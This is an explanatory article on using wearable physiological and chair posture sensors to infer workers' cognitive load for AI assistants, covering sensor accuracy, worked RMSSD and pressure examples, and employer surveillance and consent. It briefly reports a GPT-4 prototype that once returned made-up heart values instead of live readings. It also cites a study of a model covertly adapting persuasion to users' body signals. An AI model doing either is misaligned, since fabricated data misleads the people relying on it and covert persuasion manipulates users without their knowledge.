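# Physiological and posture sensors as inputs to AI assistants at work: inferring cognitive load, consent and surveillance

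## What it means to give an AI assistant readings from a worker's body

Physiological sensors measure things such as the time between heartbeats, how much the skin sweats and how fast a person breathes. Posture sensors record how the person sits or stands. Researchers use these readings to study how hard pilots, surgeons and drivers are working mentally. More recently, developers have begun passing them to AI assistants so that the assistants can adapt to the user's state. An AI assistant here means software built on a large language model that answers questions and drafts text. In a workplace, these readings could make the assistant less annoying, but they also put information about an employee's body on computers that her employer may control.

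A hypothetical claims handler at an insurance company wears a wristband and sits on a cushion with pressure sensors. All day she works with an AI assistant that summarises policies, drafts letters to claimants and passes on messages from colleagues. When software estimates that she is overloaded, the assistant gives her shorter answers and holds back notifications until the estimate falls. Researchers have built most parts of this set-up.

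### Why developers want the readings

Without sensors, the assistant has only what the handler types or shares with it. Gellisch and Burr (2025), in *Establishing a real-time biomarker-to-LLM interface*, point out that such text is filtered and late, since people write what they choose to say. The handler is unlikely to type that she is overloaded while she is, because typing it is one more task. *GazeMind* (2026), a project of Meta Reality Labs and others, estimates mental load from eye movements tracked by smart glasses. It is intended to support much the same two changes as the claims handler's assistant, deferring notifications while demand is high and simplifying answers when the user is overwhelmed.

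A decent theory explains why timing should matter. *Towards Cognitive Load Inference for Attention Management in Ubiquitous Systems*, by Pejović, Gjoreski and colleagues, draws on models of multitasking in which a person interrupted during a complex task has to store the task's current state in memory, where it decays, and retrieve it afterwards. A message that arrives while the handler is reconciling two repair estimates therefore disrupts her more than the same message between claims. Early results are consistent with this. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), an experiment with 32 people doing web-based tasks, timing an assistant's help by skin and mouse signals improved both accuracy and workload. It is not yet known whether the benefit would last through a year of claims handling.

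### From heartbeat to shorter answer

The data pass through four steps: signal, feature, load estimate, and a change in what the assistant does.

A signal is the raw stream of readings from a sensor. The handler's wristband records the times between her heartbeats and the conductance of her skin, and the cushion records the pressure at many points under her. These streams are hard to use directly, so software reduces them to features, which are numbers computed over a stretch of time. *Non-Invasive Physiological Metrics for Cognitive Load Assessment in Training and Operational Contexts* (Alsanousi and Prabhu, 2026) calls features "metrics" and distinguishes them from signals. This distinction is useful because software can compute a poor feature from a good sensor's readings.

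One common feature is RMSSD, a measure of heart rate variability, that is, of how much the time between beats varies. With N intervals RR₁ to RR_N between beats, in milliseconds, it is

$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(RR_{i+1}-RR_i)^2}$$

Suppose four of the handler's intervals are 812, 845, 803 and 838 milliseconds. The successive differences are 33, −42 and 35, and RMSSD is about 37. An hour later, while she works on a difficult claim, the intervals are 742, 751, 739 and 747, and RMSSD is about 10. Her heart is beating faster and more evenly. Real systems use longer stretches. Gellisch and Burr compute RMSSD over a rolling 60 seconds and update it every five.

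A model then turns the features into a load estimate, which is a number or a label such as "high". Unlike the earlier data, which describe her body, this estimate is a claim about her mind. Software often makes the estimate relative to her own usual readings, called a personal baseline. The model may be a small statistical model or a language model. GazeMind gives a language model a table of eye-movement features and gets back "low", "moderate" or "high" with a written explanation.

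In the last step, the assistant receives the estimate, most simply as plain text. *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, gives the model a few lines that include the user's readiness as a percentage and an instruction to treat the state as "descriptive context, not diagnosis or certainty". A fuller version adds an instruction not to override the user's choices because of that state. A rule can hold back notifications without a language model.

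Gellisch and Burr built a working system that feeds heart data to an AI assistant. A chest strap sent beat intervals to a small computer, which calculated the features and posted them to a cloud server, from which OpenAI's GPT-4 fetched them. GPT-4 interpreted the features itself, without a separate estimate of cognitive load. When it asked a participant an easy question and then a hard one, heart rate rose from 58 to 65.5 beats a minute and RMSSD fell from 52 to 26 milliseconds. This was one demonstration, and Gellisch and Burr do not present it as a validated test. One of their five measures, the ratio of slow to fast variation in the heartbeat, fell from 1.30 to 0.49, although strain is usually expected to raise it (they note that this interpretation is controversial). A more worrying problem for deployment is that the model once returned made-up heart values instead of the live ones,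 which they fixed by adjusting the software. In the claims handler's case, a fault like that would mean she got shorter answers because of made-up heart data.

### Who might see the data

Much depends on where each computation runs and who owns the machine. The table takes the four obvious parties in the handler's case.

| Step | Worker | Employer | Sensor maker | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
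| Signal | If the device's app displays it | If it runs the software that collects the readings | If readings pass through the maker's app or servers | Only if raw readings go to the model |
| Feature | Seldom | If it runs the software that computes it | If the maker computes it | If it goes into the model's input |
| Load estimate | Only if the assistant displays it | If it sits on the employer's systems | If the maker sells the estimate as a service | If it goes into the model's input |
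| Changed behaviour | Yes, though perhaps not the reason for it | If it keeps logs of chats and messages | Normally not | Yes, since its model writes the shorter answer |

The company that rents out the server is an easily forgotten fifth party. In Gellisch and Burr's prototype, an outside cloud host stored the features, and anyone with a valid access key could download the latest reading, a chosen period or the entire history at once. The model also analysed the last 200 beat intervals, so its provider received something very close to the raw signal. If the second and third steps ran on the handler's own device, the outside companies would receive little more than a label such as "high".

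Even without access to the sensor, an employer with the chat logs could infer a fair part of the handler's load from stretches of short answers and delayed messages. The handler herself may see the least. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) examines persuasive dialogue in which a language model adapts to users' body signals without their request or knowledge. Nothing in the technology prevents the same arrangement in an office.

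### How mental effort reaches the heart, skin and breathing

The autonomic nervous system runs bodily functions that people mostly do not consciously control, such as heartbeat and sweating. Its sympathetic branch readies the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch slows the body down and lets it recover. *Evaluating the Effects of Different Cognitive Tasks on Autonomic Nervous System Responses* explains that when mental demand rises, the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning, influences the heart through the vagus nerve. Parasympathetic influence falls and sympathetic activity grows, so the heart speeds up and its beats become more evenly spaced. Sympathetic activity also stimulates the sweat glands, which makes the skin conduct electricity better. Breathing tends to quicken, but people can also control it at will, and talking disrupts it, which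 matters for someone who spends half the day on the phone. Once the demand has passed, the parasympathetic branch reverses these changes.

The heart responds to thinking, but also to a warm room, a flight of stairs and emotional stimuli, which are processed by a brain region called the amygdala. *Detection of Cognitive Load Modulation by EDA and HRV* describes separating emotion from cognition in heart and skin signals as the main challenge facing researchers. Alsanousi and Prabhu conclude that heart measures mainly indicate general arousal and cannot measure cognitive load on their own.

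### Cognitive load and the states that resemble it

Cognitive load is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up at a given moment. The same flood claim may fill a trainee's capacity but barely occupy a colleague with twenty years' experience. Alsanousi and Prabhu, who define load by the demand on that capacity, distinguish it from mental effort, the resources a person puts in. Someone who has stopped trying can still have a demanding claim to handle. Many writers treat cognitive load as a synonym for mental workload, a broader term. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, collected 68 definitions of mental workload and found none that the whole field accepts.

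In everyday use, stress is the reaction of body and mind to pressure or threat. The international ergonomics standard ISO 10075-1 instead uses "mental stress" for all the outside influences that affect a person mentally, and "mental strain" for their immediate effect within that person, as Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) explain in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*. A vendor who cites the standard and a worker who says she is stressed may therefore mean different things by "stress".

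Fatigue is a loss of alertness and readiness to continue. It can result from too much demand, or from too little when the work is monotonous. Attention is focusing the mind on one thing at the expense of others, and emotion is a feeling such as anger, fear or pleasure.

These states can vary separately over an ordinary day. When the handler works through two contradictory surveyors' reports with no deadline, her load is high and her stress is low. When a claimant shouts at her about a simple windscreen claim, she is angry and stressed, though the claim needs little thought. By four o'clock, on her fortieth routine claim, she is tired and underloaded. Then a message from her daughter's school takes all her attention away from her work. At least one of these distinctions has experimental support. *fNIRS, EEG, ECG, and GSR reveal an effect of complex, dynamically changing environments* reports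 that such environments affected people's cognitive load and emotional state but not their physiological stress.

An assistant that confuses these states will do the wrong thing. Shorter answers may help the handler with the surveyors' reports but not with the shouting, and if she is tired, she probably needs a break. She may also be willing to reveal that she is busy but not that she is angry.

### Checking an estimate against what people report

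The usual way to test a load estimate is to compare it with ratings from NASA-TLX, the Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the workload of a task they have just done. Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed it in the 1980s, originally for aviation. NASA calls it the gold standard for measuring subjective workload and lets anyone use it for free. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), nearly 10 per cent of the 2024 papers at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, used it.

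People filling in the questionnaire give six ratings, each from 0 to 100 in steps of five: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance (where a high number means poor performance), effort and frustration. In the original procedure, they also pick, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that mattered more to the task. Each scale is then weighted by the number of times they picked it. Many researchers now skip this step and take the plain average.

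If the handler rates the flood claim 80 for mental demand, 10 for physical demand, 70 for time pressure, 35 for performance, 75 for effort and 60 for frustration, the plain average is 55. If her choices give mental demand a weight of 5, time pressure 4, effort 3, frustration 2, performance 1 and physical demand 0, the weighted score is about 71. The plain average counts physical demand equally, though it hardly applies to desk work. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review of 556 papers in which the average score was 42, and two samples of people who scored 12 and 15 while doing nothing but waiting.

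Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* defined workload as the burden on a person of reaching a certain level of performance. That burden has no physical unit, and there is no separate "actual" workload to look up. Only the person can say what the task was like for her, so researchers judge other measures, including sensor readings, against her questionnaire ratings.

Hart and Staveland acknowledged that people remember the latest moments best, bring preconceptions to the task, and differ in what they take "workload" to mean. A single rating at the end of an hour also hides how the load varied during it. GazeMind's developers therefore asked for a rating every 15 to 30 seconds, which is feasible in a study but would be intolerable in an office. On the frustration scale, people rate how insecure, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt, so a model trained to reproduce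 the overall score partly learns to detect stress and emotion. A builder who wants to measure only load would do better to look at the mental demand rating separately.

A more basic problem is that different measures of workload disagree. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) describe one study in which people's ratings and the readings of five physiological sensors were largely independent of one another. They also list ten comparisons of NASA-TLX ratings with performance on demanding tasks, and higher reported workload went with worse performance in only four. So when the claims handler's wristband indicates high workload and she reports low, no third measure can settle which is right. As one option, Matthews and colleagues suggest judging a measure by whether it predicts something important, such as errors, rather than whether it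 captures true workload. That seems the better test for the claims handler. If holding her messages at the moments the software picks leads to fewer mistakes and a less exhausting day, there is reason to place some trust in its estimate, even if it's unclear exactly what it measures.

### The questions to answer, in order

Anyone who builds or approves such a system must answer several questions. Asking whether the estimate tracks cognitive load before working on consent saves effort, because consent cannot make up for an estimate that doesn't. Checking the law early is still prudent, since it may rule out the whole plan.

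1. What should improve for the worker, and could something without sensors achieve it? A button that holds messages for an hour needs no heartbeat.
2. Which signals suit the job and the place, what besides load changes them, and does posture add anything?
3. Does the estimate hold up during ordinary work, for people whose data did not train it?
4. What exactly will the assistant change, and what happens to the worker when the estimate is wrong?
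5. Does she understand what else the readings could reveal, and can she refuse without paying for it?
6. What stops the employer from seeing the data, or from using them later to judge her?
7. Does the law where she works allow it?

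## Choosing physiological sensors and knowing what each one measures

Most sensors that people will happily wear all day sit on the wrist and measure the heart or the skin, which respond only indirectly to mental effort. Sensors that measure the brain have to be worn on the head. Anyone choosing sensors for the claims handler therefore has to weigh comfort against a more direct measure, with little evidence from jobs like hers. *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (Diarra, Theurel and Paty, 2025) covers 35 studies of people doing real or realistic work, and only 9 per cent of those studies concerned offices.

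### The pulse

The optical sensor in a smartwatch shines light into the skin and measures how much of it the blood absorbs, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). Each heartbeat pushes more blood through the small vessels, so the absorption rises and falls with the pulse. Software times the gaps between the peaks, which mark the pulse's arrival at the wrist. A chest strap times the heartbeat itself by detecting the heart's electrical signal, as a hospital electrocardiogram (ECG) does.

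Under cognitive load, heart rate usually rises and heart rate variability (HRV) falls. *The Validity of Physiological Measures to Identify Differences in Intrinsic Cognitive Load* (Ayres, Lee and colleagues, 2021), a review of 33 experiments, reports that heart rate changes show up sooner. HRV takes longer because software needs a run of beats to compute it. About a minute can be enough for RMSSD, one measure of HRV, in someone at rest. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of studies that used a flight-like multitasking test, reports that measures that split the heartbeat into slow and fast rhythms need at least five minutes of clean data.

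The same review concludes that HRV separates work from rest well but is less sensitive to how hard the work is. The few experiments that Ayres and colleagues collected fit this conclusion. HRV distinguished easier from harder versions of a task in all three experiments with memory tests, but in none of the three that simulated real activities such as driving or surgery. Heart rate distinguished them in all four simulation experiments that measured it. Long tasks mix thinking with idle moments, which blurs the HRV signal, and a day of claims handling has plenty of both.

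Movement spoils optical pulse readings. In *Beyond Productivity*, Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues (2026) had 21 developers at the software company SAP wear a research wristband during four days of ordinary work. The researchers had to exclude nearly a third of the 382 recorded tasks from the pulse analysis, but only 11 for skin conductance and temperature. Comfort is a smaller problem. In *Reliability Assessment of Wearable Technologies for Physiological Measurements*, a comparison of devices by Brandebusemeyer, Georgi and Arnrich (2026), 17 of 20 people rated a Google Pixel Watch 2 comfortable, and 16 of 18 developers said a research wristband did not disturb them at work.

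### One low reading and its many causes

Suppose the handler's sensor records beat intervals of 800, 820, 790, 830 and 810 milliseconds. They differ by 20, −30, 40 and −20, so

$$\text{RMSSD}=\sqrt{\frac{20^2+(-30)^2+40^2+(-20)^2}{4}}=\sqrt{825}\approx 28.7\text{ ms}$$

The result means little by itself, because healthy people differ widely. Suppose, then, that her usual readings at her desk average 42 milliseconds, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a reading from the average) of 8. Her position relative to this personal baseline is

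$$z=\frac{28.7-42}{8}\approx -1.7$$

or 1.7 standard deviations low. If her readings follow a bell curve, about one in twenty is this low on a perfectly ordinary day. With a reading every five minutes, that makes about five in eight hours.

The software might label this reading "high load". These would do just as well as explanations:

- She has had a strong coffee, and caffeine is a stimulant.
- She took the stairs, and her heart has not yet settled.
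- She is coming down with something, which she may not want her employer to learn from a wristband.
- The room is hot, so her heart is working harder to send blood to the skin.
- A claimant has just made her angry.

Researchers try to exclude such causes with controls that an insurance office cannot impose. In *Pulse vs. R-R Interval*, Casanova-Lizón, Sarabia and colleagues (2026) told 23 healthy adults to avoid caffeine, alcohol and strenuous exercise for 24 hours before a test. They kept the laboratory at 21 to 22 °C and had everyone breathe in time with a metronome.

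Heart signals reflect arousal, the body's general state of activation, fairly directly, but they reflect thinking only through its effect on arousal. The autonomic nervous system also raises or lowers arousal for many other reasons, so inferring cognitive load from heart signals would be difficult even with a perfect sensor.

Suppose, for illustration, that the handler is heavily loaded for a quarter of the day, and that a reading this low turns up in 9 per cent of her heavily loaded periods and 3 per cent of the rest. The low reading is then three times as likely under heavy load. Yet half of her low readings will come from periods when she was not heavily loaded, because those periods are three times as common.

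Knowing what a worker is doing helps in estimating her cognitive load. In the SAP study, the kind of task, its length and whether the developer used generative AI explained about 32 per cent of the variation in developers' ratings of their own load. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues then added 11 wristband measures, one at a time. Only the variability of skin temperature made a detectable difference, explaining a further 1.4 per cent of the variation. Heart rate, RMSSD and skin conductance did not. The study was too small to rule out weak effects, but it gives little support for an assistant that relies on a wristband and ignores the task.

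### Sweat and skin temperature

An electrodermal activity (EDA) sensor applies a small constant voltage between two electrodes on the skin and measures the current, which rises as the sweat glands fill their ducts with salty fluid. *Hybrid Feature Learning for Wearable Stress Detection* notes that this happens even when no sweat is visible. The signal has two parts, a level that drifts over minutes or hours and short peaks that follow events. Both tend to rise with load. The peaks come quickly. In *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement with Simple Moving Average*, the skin responded on average 2.9 seconds after a video began.

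Only the sympathetic branch of the nervous system controls the sweat glands, so Diarra and colleagues describe EDA as a "pure" index of arousal. But an index of arousal is of limited use for measuring thinking. *Rapid, Large, and Synchronous Sweat and Cardiovascular Responses Upon Minor Stimuli* found large responses to stimuli as minor as a hand clap or a deep breath, as well as to mental stress. Ayres and colleagues cite a study in which EDA measures explained only about 22 per cent of the variation in cognitive load.

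EDA tracked cognitive load poorly in the device comparison by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues. Participants watched a stream of letters and indicated whether each matched the one shown one, two or three letters earlier. They made more errors at each harder level, but their skin conductance did not differ significantly between levels. In a second analysis, which added a group wearing a newer wristband, conductance was higher during a slow breathing exercise than during the two easier letter tasks. A car horn had startled everyone shortly before the exercise, and their conductance may not have returned to normal. An assistant that treated high conductance as high load would have held back messages from people who were relaxing.

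Temperature also affects the readings. Sweating is among the body's first responses to heat and often begins before a person feels too warm, according to *Wearable Sensing for Personal Thermal Comfort in the Built Environment*. Cold skin responds more weakly, which can hide real differences. The palm side of the hand has more sweat glands than the wrist and usually gives a better signal, but nine of the 20 people in the device comparison found a sensor with finger electrodes uncomfortable. Someone who types all day would probably find it even more uncomfortable.

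Many wristbands also contain a thermometer. Stress and mental effort can cool the skin by narrowing the blood vessels near its surface. Diarra and colleagues describe several studies in which the nose cooled as load rose, a change that an infrared camera can detect from a distance. Wrist temperature is harder to interpret. The SAP study linked higher load to steadier skin temperature, whereas an earlier study by the same group had linked higher load to warmer skin. Skin also warms and cools slowly, so its temperature is better for tracking slow trends than for judging load just before an interruption. A draught, a sleeve or a loose strap can also change the reading.

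### Breathing

A chest band stretches with each breath, and software counts the breaths. Grassmann, Vlemincx and colleagues (2016), in *Respiratory Changes in Response to Cognitive Load*, reviewed the experiments and found that people breathe faster during demanding mental work, while the depth of their breathing stays fairly stable. Breathing rate has an advantage over heart measurements because it might pick up mental effort in people who work on their feet. According to *The Importance of Respiratory Rate Monitoring*, adding a mental task to physical exercise raises breathing rate above its level during the exercise alone.

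At 15 breaths a minute, each breath takes four seconds. Measuring a usable rate takes several breaths, so a response takes perhaps half a minute to show. The band is no use during the handler's telephone calls because talking disrupts breathing. Faster breathing also lowers HRV, which complicates her heart data. The band has to stay snug around her chest all day, and some people will refuse to wear it for that reason alone.

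### Pupils and gaze

Eye trackers are cameras mounted in glasses or below a screen. They measure pupil width, blinks, fixations (when the gaze rests on something) and saccades (the quick jumps between fixations). The pupil widens within a second or so of mental effort, but it also responds to light, so opening a white document on a dark screen can shrink it while the worker is thinking hard. Reflections from ordinary spectacles also interfere with the camera. Tracking glasses are a considerable burden for someone who doesn't need glasses, while a tracker on the monitor adds no weight but can't follow her eyes when she turns away.

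Pupil width is open to the same objection as other bodily signals, that it shows arousal, because the nervous system that regulates arousal also controls the pupil. Emotion widens the pupil too. Gaze is less open to this objection because where people look depends partly on their own decisions. For example, coffee can raise a handler's arousal but is unlikely to make them reread a policy clause.

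Gaze, though, also depends on the task, so a change in task can be mistaken for a change in load. Ayres and colleagues explain that searching many locations under high load produces frequent, short fixations, while studying one item carefully produces long ones. People blink less during visually demanding work but more when they are tired. In *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking*, Sale, Stolar and colleagues (2026) used a webcam to film 72 people doing four simulated tasks at once. The participants' eyes moved up and down faster at the highest load, in a pattern that matched the layout of the display. If the insurer redesigned its claims screen, the handler's gaze could change while her load stayed the same. A builder would need to recalibrate for each new layout, or at least check that the old rule still works.

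### Measuring the brain

EEG electrodes pick up small voltage changes produced by currents in the brain's nerve cells. Software separates the signal into frequency bands, and the two most relevant here are theta (4 to 8 cycles a second) and alpha (8 to 12). Diarra and colleagues report that when cognitive load rises, theta grows stronger at the front of the head and alpha weakens further back. In realistic simulations, such EEG readings from air traffic controllers agreed closely with the controllers' own ratings of their load. The voltages change within milliseconds, but estimating the strength of a band takes a few seconds of signal.

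Findings on EEG conflict. Ayres and colleagues say that alpha at the back of the head increases with load, while Diarra and colleagues report that it decreases. In the Ayres sample, brain measures matched differences in people's task performance in only 11 of 34 cases, the lowest rate of any group of sensors. Most of these cases used single EEG bands, and combining bands may well work better. Still, a vendor should be able to say whether each band should rise or fall with load and show that it does so for this kind of work.

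Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a headband that shines near-infrared light through the forehead and measures what comes back. Software then works out how much oxygen the blood in the outer layer of the brain is carrying. Active regions receive more oxygen-rich blood, but this takes several seconds, so fNIRS is slower than EEG. It needs no gel, however, and tolerates movement and electrical noise better. Hair blocks the light, so fNIRS is largely confined to the forehead. Diarra and colleagues describe a study of office tasks in which oxygenated blood at the front of the brain increased during demanding work, in line with people's own ratings. They also cite evidence that the response shrinks with practice, as a measure of cognitive load should, because the same task takes up less of an expert's capacity.

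EEG and fNIRS measure thinking more directly than pulse does because they take their readings from the brain, but they also respond to things other than mental effort. A fall in EEG alpha activity also accompanies stress, anxiety and general arousal, according to one of the studies that Diarra and colleagues review. Muscle activity from talking or clenching the jaw can drown out the brain signal in EEG. Even a clean signal does not show what the effort is for. If the handler is busy worrying about a message from her daughter's school, shortening the assistant's summary of a flood claim will not help her.

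These devices are also the hardest to use every day. Iarlori, Perpetuini and colleagues (2024), in *An Overview of Approaches and Methods for the Cognitive Workload Estimation*, warn that headgear with electrodes or light sensors can be uncomfortable in many settings. EEG may also need frequent recalibration, which office workers seem unlikely to tolerate every morning.

### Consumer watches and research devices

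For heart rate, a good consumer watch is often accurate enough. Casanova-Lizón and colleagues compared a Garmin Forerunner 955 with an ECG and found almost perfect correlation at rest. *Validation of nocturnal resting heart rate and heart rate variability* (Dial, Hollander and colleagues, 2025) tested wearables over 536 nights and found that two generations of the Oura ring measured resting heart rate with an average error below 2 per cent. Measurement is easier at night because sleeping people keep still. *Accuracy of Heart Rate Measurement Under Transient States* found that wrist devices do worse by day when the heart rate changes quickly, although averaging over a longer period helps.

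When people were seated, however, 95 per cent of the Garmin's RMSSD readings were expected to fall between 41 per cent too low and 118 per cent too high. If the handler's true RMSSD were 28.7, her watch might show anything from about 17 to 63.

Heart rate variability is much more sensitive to errors in beat timing than heart rate is. Suppose the sensor detects one beat 30 milliseconds late in the five intervals from earlier, so that 820 and 790 become 850 and 760. The average interval is still 810 milliseconds and the heart rate is still 74 beats a minute, but RMSSD jumps from 28.7 to 63, from well below her baseline to well above it.

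Missed beats also distort measurements of heart rate variability. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring for patients with post-acute infection syndromes?*, a review of reviews, reports that an Apple Watch missed about 10 per cent of beats, while a Polar H10 chest strap was highly accurate. *Effects of Missing Data on Heart Rate Variability Measured From A Smartwatch* found poor agreement on RMSSD between a Garmin watch and a Polar heart monitor outside the laboratory, though in only five people.

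A research wristband does not necessarily solve this. *Quality in Question* tested three consumer devices alongside the EmbracePlus, the research wristband that the SAP developers wore. According to Brandebusemeyer and colleagues, the EmbracePlus did no better than the consumer devices, and agreement with ECG was limited, especially during movement. In their own comparison, the Pixel Watch 2 registered the expected rise in heart rate when people jogged on the spot, but the Empatica E4, a research wristband used in many published studies, did not. The E4 also gave higher RMSSD values than a research sensor on the finger in every task. Nobody wore an ECG, so the study cannot show which of the two was more accurate.

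Research devices give access to the raw data, which a builder needs to find out why an estimate is wrong. The Pixel Watch 2 has an EDA sensor, but its maker does not disclose the output format, so the researchers could not use its EDA readings or raw pulse signal and could not calculate HRV.

This evidence favours a chest strap if the system depends on HRV, and a watch if it needs only heart rate. The Garmin's repeated RMSSD readings of the same person were consistent, so comparing the handler with a baseline from her own watch is more defensible than comparing her with a published norm. That baseline should not be reused if she changes device. Empatica has discontinued the E4, and in the comparison its successor recorded lower skin conductance but many more peaks, though different people wore the two devices.

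### Matching the sensor to the work

In the review by Ayres and colleagues, self-rating questionnaires outperformed every group of sensors, detecting a difference between easier and harder tasks in 30 of 32 cases. A sensor is worth using where asking would interrupt the work or come too late. For the handler, that sensor is probably a watch, with her heart rate read alongside the type of task and a movement signal that can rule out climbing stairs as the cause of a rise. Headgear makes more sense for an air traffic controller, whose mistakes are far more serious than an uncomfortable shift.

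The last column of the table gives the number of cases in that review in which each measure detected a difference. The counts come mostly from short laboratory tasks, so they probably overstate how well the measures would work during a working day.

| Sensor | Work it suits | Wearing it for a day | Specific to load? | Detected a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical pulse: heart rate | Seated work, trends over minutes | Easy | Low | 6 of 7 |
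| Chest strap: HRV | Seated work with long, steady tasks | Tolerable for some | Low | 4 of 8 |
| EDA | Quiet work at a constant temperature | Easy on the wrist, awkward on the fingers | Low | 11 of 13 |
| Skin temperature | Slow trends in a stable room | Easy | Low, with conflicting results | Not counted |
| Breathing band | Silent work, including some physical work | Tolerable for some | Low to moderate | 3 of 4 |
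| Pupil width | Screen work in constant light | Glasses, or nothing if the tracker is on the screen | Moderate | 8 of 11 |
| Blinks and gaze | Screen work with a fixed layout | As for the pupil | Moderate, but depends on the task | Blinks 6 of 6, fixations 3 of 3 |
| EEG | High-stakes work with little talking | Hard | Moderate to high | 23 of 34 for all brain measures |
| fNIRS | High-stakes work with some movement | Hard, though it needs no gel | Moderate to high | Included in the EEG figure |

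## What posture says about mental load

The claims handler's cushion can detect that she is leaning towards her screen. She may be concentrating on a difficult claim, or she may have a sore back or a habit of sitting that way. Software that recognises a forward lean almost every time can therefore still be a poor guide to cognitive load. Developers of smart chairs have made good progress on recognising how people sit, but there is much less evidence on what posture reveals about the mind.

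### How sensors capture posture

Most smart chairs use pressure sensors. The office chair in *Sensor-Based and AI-Driven Ergonomic Seated Posture Detection for Workplace Risk Prevention* (Teixeira, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026) has a 32-centimetre-square pressure mat in the seat and six separate sensors in the backrest. *Towards GroupSense* (Wu, Cmentowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design, with one load cell, a sensor that measures weight, under each of a chair's four legs. This design costs less and works with any upholstery, but it produces only four readings, twice a second.

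Motion sensors track posture and movement. In *Correlation Between Pain Intensity and Trunk Sway in Seated Posture*, Oliosi, Júlio and colleagues (2025) strapped a smartphone to office workers' chests and used its built-in sensors to estimate trunk tilt. An augmented-reality headset, which overlays digital images on the wearer's view, tracks head position and often the eyes and hands.

Cameras can monitor posture without touching the body. *A Smart System for Continuous Sitting Posture Monitoring, Assessment, and Personalized Feedback* (Odesola, Kulon and colleagues, 2025) describes how software can locate the neck, shoulders and hips in an image and work out posture from their positions. This technique, pose estimation, needs good light and a clear view. A webcam on top of a monitor doesn't capture the hips and is badly placed to detect someone leaning straight towards it, because the lean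 shows up mainly as a larger head and shoulders. It also films the worker's face and the room behind her, so many people will object to it more than to a sensor cushion.

### Finding the centre of pressure

Software often reduces the seat readings to the centre of pressure, the point at which a person's weight acts on the seat. It is the average of the sensors' positions, weighted by the load on each. If sensor *i* sits at position (xᵢ, yᵢ) and carries load fᵢ, then

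$$x=\frac{\sum f_i x_i}{\sum f_i},\qquad y=\frac{\sum f_i y_i}{\sum f_i}$$

Suppose the handler's cushion has a sensor at each corner of a square. The middle of the square is (0, 0), the front right corner is (1, 1) and the rear left corner is (−1, −1). While she leans back, each front sensor carries 8 kilograms and each rear sensor 12. The left and right sides balance, so x is 0, and

$$y=\frac{8+8-12-12}{40}=-0.2$$

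She then shifts forward and to the right. The front left sensor now carries 8 kilograms, the front right 12, the rear left 9 and the rear right 11. This gives x = 0.15 and y = 0, so the centre of pressure has moved by

$$\sqrt{0.15^2+0.2^2}=0.25$$

If one unit is 20 centimetres, the distance is 5 centimetres. Wu and colleagues calculate this distance from each second to the next and average it over a minute. The result, which they call posture activity, measures how much a person shifts about.

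A person can sit in different ways and have the same centre of pressure. For example, 10 kilograms on each corner of the seat gives the same centre as 15 on two opposite corners and 5 on the other two. Teixeira and colleagues therefore also use the pressure and contact area in each quarter of the seat.

### Recognising how someone sits

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2013), in *Smart Chair*, put just four sensors under a chair's legs and identified seven postures with 84 per cent accuracy in a test with five people. Odesola and colleagues used dense pressure mats on the seat and backrest and reached 98 per cent for 19 postures, but all their data came from one person, who held each posture for about 25 seconds. The test readings must have closely resembled the training readings, so the 98 per cent figure is weak evidence of how accurate the chair would be for the same person next week, or for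 anybody else.

In a harder test by Teixeira and colleagues, a model classified ten postures with 81 per cent accuracy under controlled conditions, for people whose data was not used to train it. Accuracy fell to 66 per cent when ten other people used the chair in their own office for a working week. Random guessing would score 10 per cent, so this is still a useful result. But the office figure comes from postures that the workers adopted on request, for a minute each, while a researcher watched. Natural sitting would probably be harder to classify, because the model has to assign every reading to one of the ten postures, even when the person is between two of them.

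Colleagues can spot errors in posture detection by looking. If the software reports that a worker has crossed her legs and she hasn't, anyone can see that it is wrong, but nobody can check a claim that she is overloaded just by looking at her.

### From posture to state of mind

*What does your chair know about your stress level?* (Arnrich, Setz and colleagues, 2010) was an early attempt to make this second kind of inference. Thirty-three people took part in a laboratory stress session, though *Early Detection of Mental Stress Using Advanced Neuroimaging and Artificial Intelligence* (Al-Shargie, 2019) gives the number as 28, all men, perhaps because some recordings were unusable. The participants took the Montreal Imaging Stress Task, which combines mental arithmetic under time pressure with discouraging feedback, and a calmer control version. Their centre of pressure made more fast movements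 under stress. Using only the pressure data, a model distinguished stress from cognitive load with 73.75 per cent accuracy in people it had not been trained on.

The result was respectable for a chair, but it offers little support for using chairs to estimate mental load. The model distinguished a stressful condition from one that was demanding but not stressful, and did not measure how demanding either was. A chair that worked this way would be better at detecting a claims handler's reaction to a shouting claimant than the effort of working through two contradictory surveyors' reports.

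In *A Sitting Posture Monitoring Instrument to Assess Different Levels of Cognitive Engagement*, Bibbo, Carli and colleagues (2019) looked more directly at how posture changes as a task gets harder. They recruited 114 visitors to a technology fair in Rome and had usable recordings from 92. The visitors sat on a chair with eight hidden pressure sensors and took a Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word while ignoring the word itself. The share of people leaning back with their legs uncrossed fell from 59 per cent in the easiest part to 53 and then 30 per cent as the test got harder.

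However, everyone took the parts in the same order, and the researchers had asked them all to start by leaning back. Some would have moved anyway during a test of nearly two minutes. Some people leaned towards the screen to concentrate, while others pushed away from it, so no single posture indicated high load. The visitors learned about the sensors only afterwards. The chair had felt like any other to them, so it could record them more discreetly than a wristband could.

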